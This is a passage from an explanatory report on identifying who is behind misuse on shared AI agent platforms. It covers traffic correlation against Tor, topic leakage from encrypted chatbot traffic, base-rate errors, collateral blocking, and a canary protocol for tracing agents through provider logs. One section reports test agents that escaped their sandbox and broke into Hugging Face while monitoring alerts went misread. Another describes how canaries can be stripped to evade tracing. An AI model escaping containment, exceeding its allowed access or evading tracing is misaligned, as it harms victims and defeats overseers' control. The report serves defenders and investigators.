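The method also works in reverse, to identify who is writing to a known recipient, and this version would help find the card tester. The platform compares how often each account was active during incidents with how often it was active at other times. Suppose card attempts occurred in 20 of 220 hours. The hourly price checker was active in all 220, so its activity during the incidents is not evidence for or against that user. An account that was active in 18 of the 20 hours with attempts and only 4 of the other 200 stands out, even though a strict intersection would have discarded it the first time it was absent during an attempt.

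According to Mathewson and Dingledine, the attack fails if Alice's behaviour changes too quickly to form a pattern, if she sends the same amount in every round forever, or if the attacker cannot tell when she is sending. They conclude that people who send rarely or almost constantly are fairly safe, while those in between are the most exposed. On an agent platform, that middle group includes the ordinary customer who shops a few times a week, but not a card tester who discards each account after one use.

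Pseudonyms make the attacker's task much easier. The attacker can treat a pseudonym shared by several messages as a destination and look for the user whose activity matches it, without interference from anyone else's messages. Anyone with both the platform's activity times and the records from a shop cookie that links twenty visits could do this.

### Matching traffic at both ends of a connection

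Traffic correlation can identify someone from a single connection if the observer can watch both ends of it. Tor has to pass data on quickly to keep web browsing usable, so a burst of data that enters at one end comes out at the other a moment later. The observer matches the bursts by their timing and size, without decrypting anything. Tor's designers knew about this attack and did not try to prevent it.

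Network operators are the obvious candidates. *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (2024) describes the standard case, in which one operator's network carries traffic both from the user to the first relay and from the last relay to the website. In *Measuring and mitigating AS-level adversaries against Tor*, Nithyanand, Starov and colleagues (2015) estimated that up to 40% of Tor connections were open to correlation by network operators and 85% by a state. In China and Iran, the figure exceeded 95% in many cases. Those estimates are old, and Tor has since grown, but in the 2024 measurements its relays were concentrated in fewer networks than before. Constantinides and Vassiliou calculated from relay statistics of November 2025 that about 75% of the weight Tor uses in choosing relays lies in the fourteen countries of one intelligence-sharing alliance. They do not claim that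 those countries cooperate in this way.

Seeing both ends of a connection is of little use to an observer who cannot match them reliably, and machine learning has made this matching more accurate. With about 900 packets from each connection, *DeepCorr* (2018) reached 96% accuracy, compared with 4% for the previous best system, RAPTOR. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) dealt with noisy and incomplete recordings, and found up to 60% more of the true matches than earlier methods under heavy noise.

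The other obstacle was the number of comparisons. Matching 200,000 connections at one end with 200,000 at the other means considering 40 billion pairs. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced this exhaustive comparison with a fast search for each connection's nearest neighbours. At that scale, it was more than 14 times as fast as its predecessor, DeepCoFFEA, and slightly more accurate. It scored 0.96, where 1 means finding every true match with no false alarms.

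These results probably do not transfer directly to agent platforms. Tor forwards the data it receives, so traffic has the same timing pattern at both ends. A user who asks a cloud agent to buy shoes sends a short sentence and gets back a few lines of text, while the platform's browser loads dozens of pages from the shop. An observer might still link the user's traffic to the browser's by matching start and end times, or by matching the bursts of screen images sent if the user is watching the agent work. None of the Tor studies tested this.

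Sometimes so few people are using a service that an investigator needs no matching. On the morning of 16 December 2013, Harvard University received emails claiming that there were bombs in campus buildings. The sender had used Tor and a disposable email service. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators established that the emails had come through Tor, and Harvard found that one of its students had connected to Tor over the campus wireless network in the hours before they arrived. When an FBI agent interviewed him that evening, the student confessed that he had sent the threats to get out of a final exam.

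Nobody broke Tor's encryption. According to a measurement that Constantinides and Vassiliou cite, the network has about 550,000 active users in a typical ten-minute period. But the threat concerned Harvard and exams were about to begin, so it was reasonable to look first at people on Harvard's own network. The affidavit does not say how many of them were using Tor that morning, but there were evidently few enough for the police to talk to them.

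An agent platform with a million users can fail to hide one of them in the same way. If the shop has reason to believe that the card tester works at a particular company, and that company's network logs show only one employee connected to the platform at the time, the other 999,999 users no longer hide the card tester.

### What encrypted traffic to a language model reveals

The connection between a user and a chatbot or agent also leaks information. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, and most services send each piece, or small group of pieces, as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of the packets visible.

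In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to reveal what someone is asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted answers alone. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98%, on the same kind of scale as the Tor figures. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%), perhaps because those services send text in larger groups.

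An observer would be looking for a few conversations among very many, so McDonald and Bar Or projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the observer could find 5–20% of those conversations without any false alarms.

That projection goes further than the data support. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as test cases and none had set off a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer would wrongly flag two or three people for every 10,000 conversations, and would find the one real case at most a fifth of the time. The leak itself is real, and several providers have introduced countermeasures since McDonald and Bar Or informed them of it. Padding the packets, grouping the text and inserting extra packets each made the attack less accurate,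 but none prevented it.

Agents have more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they pause while they search, run code or generate a file. Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier recognised which of 50 specialised agents someone was using, could also tell what kind of task an agent was doing, such as searching the web or running code, 94% of the time. They could infer a person's line of work too, and their guesses improved as they observed the person using more agents. For simulated users in occupations where language models are useful, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% when they included all 923 occupations in their database.

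For someone on a shared platform, the observer in both studies would be the internet provider or whoever runs the local wireless network. This observer still would not see the shop. But if an agent made a series of card attempts between 14:00 and 14:40, a subscriber whose agent was browsing then is a better match than one whose agent was drawing a diagram, so the two kinds of evidence could reinforce each other.

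### How often the remaining candidate is innocent

All these methods produce a short list or a score, and people can easily overestimate what it proves. Suppose the platform has a test that catches 99% of card testers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. If 10,000 users had a session that hour and one of them is a card tester, the test will almost certainly flag the tester, along with about 100 honest users. The chance that a flagged user is the tester is therefore about 1%.

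| Honest users wrongly flagged | Expected number among 9,999 | Chance that a flagged user is the tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Researchers can easily miss this effect if they test a method on data where true matches are common. Hong and colleagues simulated how many connections a realistic attacker on Tor would see and how few would match. When they reduced the share of true matches accordingly, their system's score dropped from 0.96 to 0.53, and DeepCoFFEA's dropped to 0.42. Most headline accuracy figures for correlation come from easier conditions, so an investigator can't read them as the probability that a particular match is right.

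A flagged user is more likely to be the tester if the list is narrowed first. After four incidents, if customers keep their habits, 270 honest users remain besides the tester. The test with a 1% error rate would flag about three of them, so a flagged user would be the tester about 27% of the time. This assumes that the test is unrelated to why the 270 are on the list, which is that they use the shop heavily. If the test measures heavy use in any form, it will flag far more than 1% of them.

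A worse mistake is to assume that the culprit must be on the list. Suppose the tester opens a new account for every incident. None of those accounts appears twice, so the intersection removes the tester at the second incident. But if a random 1% of the million users are present each hour, an average of one innocent user will have been there for all three of the first incidents. In about 37% of such cases, exactly one innocent user will remain, and that user would appear to be the only possible culprit.

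Even when investigators have identified the right account, its owner may not be responsible. Someone could have stolen the password, or the agent could have followed instructions from a web page that the user never saw. An investigator who has reached one name by these methods has good reason to check what that session did, or to ask the bank which cards it tried. At Harvard, the network log showed only that a student had used Tor, which is legal and which others may also have done that morning. His confession connected him to the emails.

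## How misuse hides among similar sessions and what honest users pay

Finding one user among 10,000 can take several incidents, or records that only the platform holds. The shop has to act sooner, while the stolen card numbers are still coming in. If it cannot single out the user testing them, it can tolerate the attempts, slow down everyone from the platform, or refuse the platform's traffic. Refusing the traffic causes collateral blocking, which means blocking honest users because they look the same as an abuser.

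Automated defences already tend to block honest users along with attackers. When Cloudflare detects a request that is part of a known attack, the best response is often to block all other traffic from the same source. The company warns that if the source is an agent platform, this could shut out all of its customers.

### What each response costs

Suppose that 6,000 of the 9,999 honest users each place one order during the hour, with one payment attempt per order, and that the shop earns $5 on each order. The tester adds 600 attempts, bringing the total to 6,600. One user in 10,000 is responsible for one in eleven of the platform's payment attempts, so a shop that looks only at its payment log will think the platform's customers are much less honest than they are.

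Blocking the platform for an hour stops one abuser and 9,999 other people. It costs the shop $30,000 in profit, minus the profit from customers who come back later, so it makes sense only if the 600 attempts would have cost more than that in fees, disputed payments and lost goods. On a platform with 100 sessions and 60 orders, the same block costs $300. Shops lose less by blocking small platforms, so a large anonymity set gives its members some protection against blocking as well as identification. This calculation leaves out the customers' own losses, including those of people who use an agent because they find websites hard to use by hand.

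A limit on the platform's total traffic does not work much better. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes how a site that normally allows each client 10 requests a second might allow 100 from an address that several people share. By the same logic, a shop that tolerates five payment attempts per customer per hour would allow 50,000 from 10,000 customers, and the tester's 600 would go unnoticed. If the shop instead set the limit at 6,300, just above the honest total, steady traffic would reach it after 57 minutes. By then the tester would have tried about 570 of the 600 cards, and the shop would refuse everyone for the last three minutes of the hour.

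The shop could also refuse payments at random. Cloudflare says this may be unfair but is the only option when a site has no other information. Refusing half of the payments would stop about 300 card tests and 3,000 genuine orders. The actual tradeoff is probably worse, because the tester will retry after a refusal, while some customers will give up.

Delay is better targeted. If every payment takes an extra 30 seconds, someone testing 600 cards one after another needs at least five hours. Each customer waits only half a minute, though together they still lose 50 hours. Delay helps against abuse that depends on volume but does little against someone who needs only one fraudulent order to succeed.

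### The deterrence calculation

None of this gives the tester a reason to stay away tomorrow. The usual way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the chance of attribution, p, by the penalty, F, and compare the result with the gain, G. A tester who cares only about money will stop if

p × F > G

Suppose the working cards are worth $600 to the tester, and a conviction would cost $50,000 in fines and lost income. The chance of attribution then has to exceed 1.2% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If investigators could only pick one of the 10,000 users at random, the chance would be 0.01% and the expected penalty $5. The platform can identify the right account much more reliably, but if it only closes the account, the tester loses just the price of a new one.

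Honest users may suffer the penalty too, which weakens deterrence. If q is the chance that this happens to someone who has done nothing wrong, staying honest saves a person only

(p − q) × F

A block on the whole platform affects the tester and everyone else equally, so p − q is zero. The block works directly only by removing the tester's gain while it lasts. It may also work indirectly, because complaints from other customers give the platform a reason to look for the tester.

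| Response | Effect on the tester | Effect on honest users | Expected penalty for the tester beyond what honest users face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the attempts | Tries all 600 cards | None directly | $0 |
| Refuse half of all payments at random | About 300 attempts fail | About 3,000 orders fail at the first try | $0 |
| Add 30 seconds to every payment | Needs five hours | 30 seconds per order | $0 |
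| Block the platform for the hour | Cannot try any cards at this shop | 9,999 people shut out | $0 |
| Platform closes the tester's account | Has to open another, at a cost of, say, $20 | None, if it is the right account | $20 |
| Police get a conviction in 2% of cases | Risks $50,000 | None, if it is the right person | $1,000 |

Only the last response has an expected cost above the $600 gain. A small chance of a serious penalty can therefore deter more than the certain loss of a cheap account, provided the tester believes in the risk and lives somewhere the police can reach.

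A penalty can pass this calculation and still be terrible for honest users. Suppose everyone flagged by the earlier test, which flags 99% of testers and 1% of honest users, were fined $50,000. A tester's expected fine would be $49,000 higher than an honest user's (0.98 × $50,000), which is ample deterrence. But about 100 innocent people would be fined for every tester, so the number of wrongful penalties needs its own limit.

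### How websites treat Tor

Websites have faced the same choice with Tor for about two decades. A site sees the address of the exit, the last relay in the chain, which many users share. Tor publishes a list of its exits, so a site can easily block them all.

Khattak, Fifield and colleagues (2016), in *Do You See What I See?*, measured how often this happened in 2015. They scanned nearly all the addresses on the older, IPv4 part of the internet from Tor exits and from ordinary computers. After allowing for lost packets and offline servers, they found that at least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary connections refused Tor. They also requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through about 900 exits over five days. On average, 3.67% of requests through an exit returned an error or a block page, compared with 0.32% of requests without Tor.

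Some of these sites refused Tor by choice, while others had automatic defences that reacted to one user's abuse and then turned away whoever used the exit next. Khattak and colleagues call the second case "fate-sharing". To tell the two apart, they checked whether sites blocked old and busy exits more often, since those have had more chances to attract abuse. At the electronics retailer Best Buy, the odds of a block rose 2.4-fold for each extra percentage point of Tor's traffic that an exit was likely to carry. Two sites that used Cloudflare blocked no exit less than about 30 days old. Across all the sites, though, neither age nor capacity had a significant effect.

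Testing only home pages understates the problem, because a site may let people read but not search or log in. In *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) therefore used a full browser to test all three, and compared screenshots with those from a university computer. They visited the 500 most popular sites through 100 randomly chosen exits and ten of their own. In 20% of front-page loads, the site blocked the visitor or added an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. On the 62 sites where they could test logging in, the rate was 17% for the front page alone and 25% with a login. Shopping and social networking sites were the strictest, and half of them turned away more than 60% of the exits.

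None of the ten new exits' addresses was on any blacklist before launch. Less than three hours after launch, some lists had included all ten simply because they were Tor exits. Singh and colleagues classed only 6 of the 84 blacklists that contained Tor addresses as proactive in this way. The others reacted to abuse, and 88% of Tor exits were on at least one of these reactive lists, compared with 69% of the addresses of one commercial privacy service and only 0.3% of a large university's.

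Complaints were rare by comparison. The ten exits received 5.55 complaint emails a day for an average of about 3,050 users, or 182 a day per 100,000 users. The other exits for which the researchers could estimate this rate received far fewer per user. These figures don't measure the amount of abuse, because one email can cover thousands of break-in attempts and many victims never complain. But apart from copyright notices, nearly 90% of the complaints concerned large-scale abuse such as scanning, password guessing and spam. A network or site could detect much of this abuse from its volume and slow it down without identifying who was responsible.

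Both studies are about ten years old, and their percentages may not describe how sites treat Tor now. But users of an agent platform also share addresses, so one user's conduct affects the reputation of all of them, as it does on Tor.

### Addresses that many people share

Many people share an IP address without having chosen a privacy tool, because IPv4 addresses have run short and internet providers often put many subscribers behind one. Cloudflare points out that some people don't know their connection goes through a proxy, so advice to turn it off is useless to them. If one subscriber attacks a site, the site may block the others too. An address in a shop's log may lead police to a whole group of subscribers unless the provider also recorded which of them was using it at that moment.

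Singh and colleagues note that the newer IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that one person may switch addresses faster than a site can block them. They conclude that address blacklists are not a suitable long-term solution.

Addresses also pass from one user to another. When Wikipedia's administrators banned Tor exits by hand between 2007 and 2009, the bans typically lasted one to five years, although most computers serve as exits only briefly. The ban then fell on whoever had the address next. Similarly, an agent platform that rents machines from a cloud company could inherit an address with a bad reputation or leave one to the next customer.

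### How much of a crowd is harmful

Estimates of abuse through Tor differ widely, partly because they count different things. According to figures that Singh and colleagues collected, Cloudflare once classed 94% of requests from Tor as malicious, while the security company Distil Networks put the share at 48%, compared with 38% of requests from elsewhere. Mike Perry of the Tor Project questioned whether Cloudflare had counted every request from an exit as malicious if that exit had ever sent a malicious one. Even an accurate share of requests is a poor guide to the share of people, since a program that guesses passwords makes thousands of requests while a reader makes a few. Similarly, the card tester accounts for one in eleven payments but only one in 10,000 users.

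Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, tried to count people instead. They used data from relays where users enter the network to estimate what share went to Tor's onion services rather than to the ordinary web. The share was about 6.7% on an average day in an average country. It was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in those that are not free.

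They treat visits to onion services as a sign of probable harm, which is disputable. Lindner's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* concedes that some onion services are harmless and some ordinary websites are harmful, but argues that most onion traffic goes to content that harms society. There is evidence for this view. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis in which 206 of 1,171 onion services shared child sexual abuse material, and later measurements in which such sites were the most visited. A survey by IMDEA Networks and Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, announced in *Spanish researchers conduct the largest-ever survey of the tor network* (2026), also found sites linked to such material, fraud and cybercrime.

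As an estimate of harmful users, the 6.7% could be too high or too low. It includes people who visit harmless onion services, and it leaves out everyone who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website. It is also an average over countries, so it need not equal the share among all Tor users, and Lindner mentions small countries such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand with unusually high figures. Visits to onion services don't matter to the shop, because card testers do their damage on the ordinary web. The study does support the more modest conclusion that over 90% of Tor users in the average country were using it to reach the ordinary web.

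### What Wikipedia lost by blocking Tor

The harm a block does to honest users is hard to measure when the people it stops leave no trace. Wikipedia has tried to keep out Tor users since at least 2005, but Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found 11,363 edits to the English edition that got through between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with equal numbers of edits from three other groups in the same months. For a smaller sample, four people judged whether each edit damaged the article, without seeing who had made it.

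| Who made the edit | Edits to articles that others undid | Edits that the judges found not damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Other people without an account | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| Account holders making their first edit | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 5.5% | 92.7% |

Tor users' edits were about as good as those of other newcomers. The difference in the first column came largely from arguments, because Tor users undid other people's work much more often than most newcomers did, and other editors usually reversed those edits. When those edits are excluded, about 64% of Tor users' edits survived, compared with 65% for first-time account holders.

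Anonymity did cause trouble with Wikipedia's rule that nobody may undo more than three edits to one page within 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear violations by Tor users and only 13 in all three comparison groups. When they counted edits from different exits together, they found 102 possible violations, and in the dozens they checked, the same person seemed to be switching exits. The rule works like a limit on card attempts per customer, and Wikipedia could not enforce it against people whose actions it could not link.

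Few of the bans were for anything a user had done. Of 45,130 Wikipedia bans on Tor exits, fewer than 2% mentioned vandalism, while 77% mentioned Tor. After 2013 the block became effective, and almost all Tor editing ended, good and bad. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined Tor users' edits more closely and also found that many were in line with Wikipedia's norms.

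The 11,363 edits may not represent what Tor users would contribute if Wikipedia allowed them to edit. Tran and colleagues point out that many people give up at the first refusal, so the sample may contain too many committed activists and banned users with a grudge. The share of Tor edits that others undid fell to 28% after the block became stricter in 2013, close to the rate for other newcomers, although a stricter block might be expected to leave a worse mix. That figure rests on only 536 edits, however, and the rate fell for other newcomers too.

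### Who needs the crowd

According to research that Tran and colleagues review, people seek anonymity online when they want help, want to discuss a stigmatised subject, or want to contribute to a public project without becoming a target. Consistent with this, Tor users in their own data edited articles on politics, technology and religion more than other groups did, and articles on sport less. In countries with repressive governments, Tor may be the only safe way to read the news. On an agent platform, the person with the most to lose from being identified might be someone whose agent is comparing HIV tests or looking for a divorce lawyer.

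People who depend on anonymity need a shared service to have many users who don't. If only people with something to hide used it, an observer would learn a good deal about someone just by seeing that they used it. Thousands of people buying shoes make the service unremarkable, even though most of them would not mind if the shop knew who they were. When a site blocks the service or makes it tiresome to use, the shoe buyers can easily leave the service, and those who depend on it lose both access to the site and part of their cover.

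### One organisation behind thousands of accounts

So far each account has stood for one person. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were allegedly training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade this use, and the company did not sell access to Claude in China.

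The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a busy customer. According to 3DTested's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*, the companies bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over large pools of accounts, and one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* adds that the accounts mixed this traffic with legitimate requests. If some of those requests came from a reseller's ordinary customers, closing the accounts would have been another case of collateral blocking, because those customers would have lost access too.

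Most of the signs that exposed the campaigns could be seen only by comparing accounts. VPNCentral mentions matching network addresses and payment patterns, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, but this is still the clearest case so far of large-scale misuse hidden among ordinary AI accounts.

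The 10,000 sessions in the shop's log may come from fewer than 10,000 people. If one person held 600 accounts, a limit of five card attempts per account would allow that person 3,000 attempts, and losing one account would still leave 599. Limits per user, anonymous or not, work only as well as the checks that stop one person from signing up many times.

Cloudflare describes the tradeoff as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two." On today's web, anyone can connect without permission or giving a name, so someone a site has blocked can return under a new account. Logging in through a large provider makes people accountable, but it also lets that provider see which sites they visit. A system that is both anonymous and accountable would probably need shared rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no such system in wide use for website visitors.

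Cloudflare expects that without one, more sites will demand an account before they show anything. At the shop, this would make little difference to the 6,000 customers who log in and pay anyway. The other 3,999, who only browse, would have to identify themselves first, while the card tester could sign up with a fraudulent account.

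## Tracing an action through the model provider's logs

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out which passwords and keys the agents had touched. It did not know which language model the agents were using. The attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or might have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on private machines.

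The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Some of them had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers online. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that having the agents' records did not help until someone knew what to look for. Monitoring tools had flagged odd behaviour in the tests on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in, and staff treated both alerts as internal problems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, staff looked at the tests again but still saw no sign of a link to the break-in.

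On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

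The two companies therefore connected their investigations nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. They could do this because the agents had left the same traces in both companies' records. A shop where someone is using an agent to test stolen cards is in Hugging Face's position, but with much less evidence and probably no security team.

### The canary protocol

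In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the Hugging Face case to illustrate what they call the "observability gap". The victim sees what an agent does but not the account behind it. The model provider sees the account and the text that reaches the model, but not what the agent does with the replies. Investigators can use subpoenas and server records to close the gap in individual cases, but Chocron and colleagues doubt that such investigations could keep up with agents working at machine speed.

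Their solution is the canary, distinctive content placed where an agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to the model, so the canary ends up in the provider's logs next to an account number. The protocol has four steps:

1. Inject. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, puts the canary into something the agent is about to read. If the agent accepts messages, the investigator can simply write to it. Otherwise the investigator has to predict where it will go next and plant the canary there.
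2. Request. The investigator notes when the agent read the canary, then sends the canary and a short time window to each model provider that takes part. The window allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Search. The provider checks every session that was active in the window. The amount of work depends on how many sessions were running at the time, not on the size of the whole log.
4. Return. The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or give the result to the investigator for legal action.

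The simplest canary is lexical, meaning an exact string of characters. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a customer-support message. Any string works if it is long enough and unique within the window, and nobody has to plant it on purpose. Many shops already print a new reference number on the page that reports a declined payment. If this shop does, the card tester's agent has read hundreds of them, and the shop could ask the provider to search for one afterwards.

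Ordinary software can destroy an exact string, for example when an agent summarises a page before passing it to the model or mishears a code read out over the telephone. The alternative is a semantic canary, which is a recognisable trait such as an angry tone, a particular topic or a page layout. A trait survives rewording, but the provider needs a trained classifier to detect it, and many innocent sessions will have it too.

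### Matching several traits at once

One trait is rarely distinctive, so the investigator plants k traits, drawn at random from a longer list, and keeps the choice secret from the agent's user. The provider then returns every session in which at least m of the k traits appear.

Suppose the window contains 10,000 sessions, k is five, and each trait appears in 5% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. An innocent session has all five with probability 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, so the provider should expect 0.003 false matches. For a lower threshold, the expected number is

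10,000 × Σ C(5, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁵⁻ⁱ

where i runs from m to 5, and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i traits out of five. With m = 3, this comes to about 12.

A lower threshold allows for the classifier sometimes missing a trait. The last column uses an assumed detection rate of 90% for each planted trait.

| Traits required, out of five | Expected false matches among 10,000 sessions | Chance of finding the marked session |
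|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 92% |
| 3 | 12 | 99% |

Requiring four looks like the best compromise here, but real traits are more common than this and not independent. For example, a customer who writes angrily is also more likely to write in short sentences.

### Tests on conversation, web and cyber agents

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversation, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn chats and had a language model rewrite one human turn for each planted trait. For the web, they marked 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. For cyber agents, they built an agent on a small open model and gave it fifteen security puzzles on isolated test servers.

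Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. The search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every code planted in the puzzle servers' responses. Success depended more on where the string was placed on a page than on the search. Visible text and file names reached the model far more reliably than hidden fields, and some visible strings on web pages did so more than 60% of the time even when another language model had extracted the content first.

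Semantic canaries involved a harder tradeoff. The last column applies the measured error rates to a window of 10,000 sessions.

| Setting | Traits required | Marked inputs found | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched | False matches expected in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversation | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
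| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

There are far more of these false matches than in the worked example, mainly because the traits were common. Chocron and colleagues chose common traits so that a marked page would not look unusual. In the cyber setting, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 traits in an unmarked session, or more than one in five. If traits that common were independent, about 1% of unmarked sessions would match four out of five. The measured rate was 3.6%, which suggests that the traits tend to occur together, although that rate is based on only 150 sessions.

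Even the strictest conversation rule would flag about 20 innocent sessions in a window of 10,000, and a flagged session would be the right one only about 4% of the time. This is the base-rate problem again, and it would be worse at a large provider, which may have many more than 10,000 sessions running at once. If the agent came back under the same account and the investigator planted a new set of traits, a second search should match fewer than one of the 20 innocent accounts again, provided the errors in the two searches were independent.

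The detection rates for the web and cyber agents may be too high because the marked inputs were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find traits. Chocron and colleagues did not compare inputs of equal length.

They also tested how well canaries survive when whoever runs the agent tries to remove them. Lexical canaries do not survive a determined attempt. With semantic canaries and five planted traits, general rewording reduced detection only slightly on the web (to 96.2%) and in the cyber setting (to 92.9%), and to 83.1% in conversation. An opponent who knew the full list of possible traits cut detection to 93.9% on the web, 71.4% in the cyber setting and 19.2% in conversation. In separate cyber runs, however, the same countermeasure at least halved the number of puzzles the agent solved. Refusing all input that might be marked would hamper the agent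 even more, because it would have to discard between 43% and 84% of ordinary material, depending on the setting.

These attacks assume an opponent who controls the software between the web page and the model. A shared platform controls that software itself, and the card tester supplies only instructions. A plain reference number should therefore be enough to trace the tester's session, unless the platform's own processing removes it.

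### When the search finds nothing

The protocol cannot trace an agent whose model runs on its owner's computers, because no outside company has a log. Hugging Face could not rule out such an agent in July. It would have had to ask every major provider, and if none had found a match, it would have learned only that the model was probably private or that a provider's records were incomplete.

Tracing also depends on how long the provider keeps its logs, since it needs both the text of the session and the link to an account. If the agent never opened the page containing the canary, the logs won't contain the canary. Chocron and colleagues point out that a bad prediction of the agent's route leads to missed cases, not false accusations.

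They assume that the provider answers honestly and leave dishonest providers out of scope. In July the provider, OpenAI, was itself responsible for the agents. It did come forward, but a company in that position has a reason not to search hard, and if the provider replies that no session matched, the victim can't check.

If the platform buys its model from another company, the provider's log identifies only the platform's account, and the shop probably knew the platform's name already. The provider's answer still narrows 10,000 sessions to one, but identifying the user also requires the platform's cooperation. The platform would have to use the session's time and content to find the user in its own records.

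### Demands that start from a clue

A canary search examines every session in the window to find one. Software goes through what thousands of people asked their agents to do, although the investigator never sees the other sessions and no employee has to read them. Courts in the United States have been arguing for several years about searches of this type, called reverse searches. Police ordinarily ask a company for a known suspect's records, but in a reverse search they have a clue and ask the company whose records match it.

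Police may look for a suspect by place or by search term. With a geofence warrant, they draw a boundary around a crime scene and ask which phones were inside it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police in Colorado and Pennsylvania have also asked Google who had searched for particular words, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has upheld such a demand.

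More recently, investigators have used prompts to seek a user's identity. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, reported on a case that a court in Maine had just unsealed. Federal agents had spent a year trying to identify the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. According to Stanford CIS (2025), the internet law centre at Stanford University, the administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and quoted specific prompts and parts of the replies. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to trace those prompts to an account. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the government's demands included the person's other conversations, name, address and payment details.

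Lawyers disagree about whether this was a targeted search or a reverse search. Best Lawyers calls it targeted because the government sought one suspect's chats, and contrasts it with a demand for every user who asked about some subject. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls it a reverse search because OpenAI had to use prompts to identify an unknown user. Stanford CIS (2026) takes a similar view and contrasts it with a later FBI warrant to the AI company xAI, which named a suspect the FBI had already identified.

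Both descriptions fit, because the government wanted one person but the company could find that person only by comparing the prompts with other people's. The risk to those other people depends on how distinctive the text is. An exact quotation from a long, odd prompt will match one account, as a lexical canary would, while a question about how to pick a lock could match thousands.

### Chatrie v. United States

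The leading case on reverse searches is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police learned little from witnesses and cameras except that he seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery.

Google supplied the data in three stages, under a procedure it had worked out with law enforcement. It first gave the police the movements of 19 users without their names. The police picked nine, and Google provided two hours of movements for each, including places outside the boundary. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left straight afterwards.

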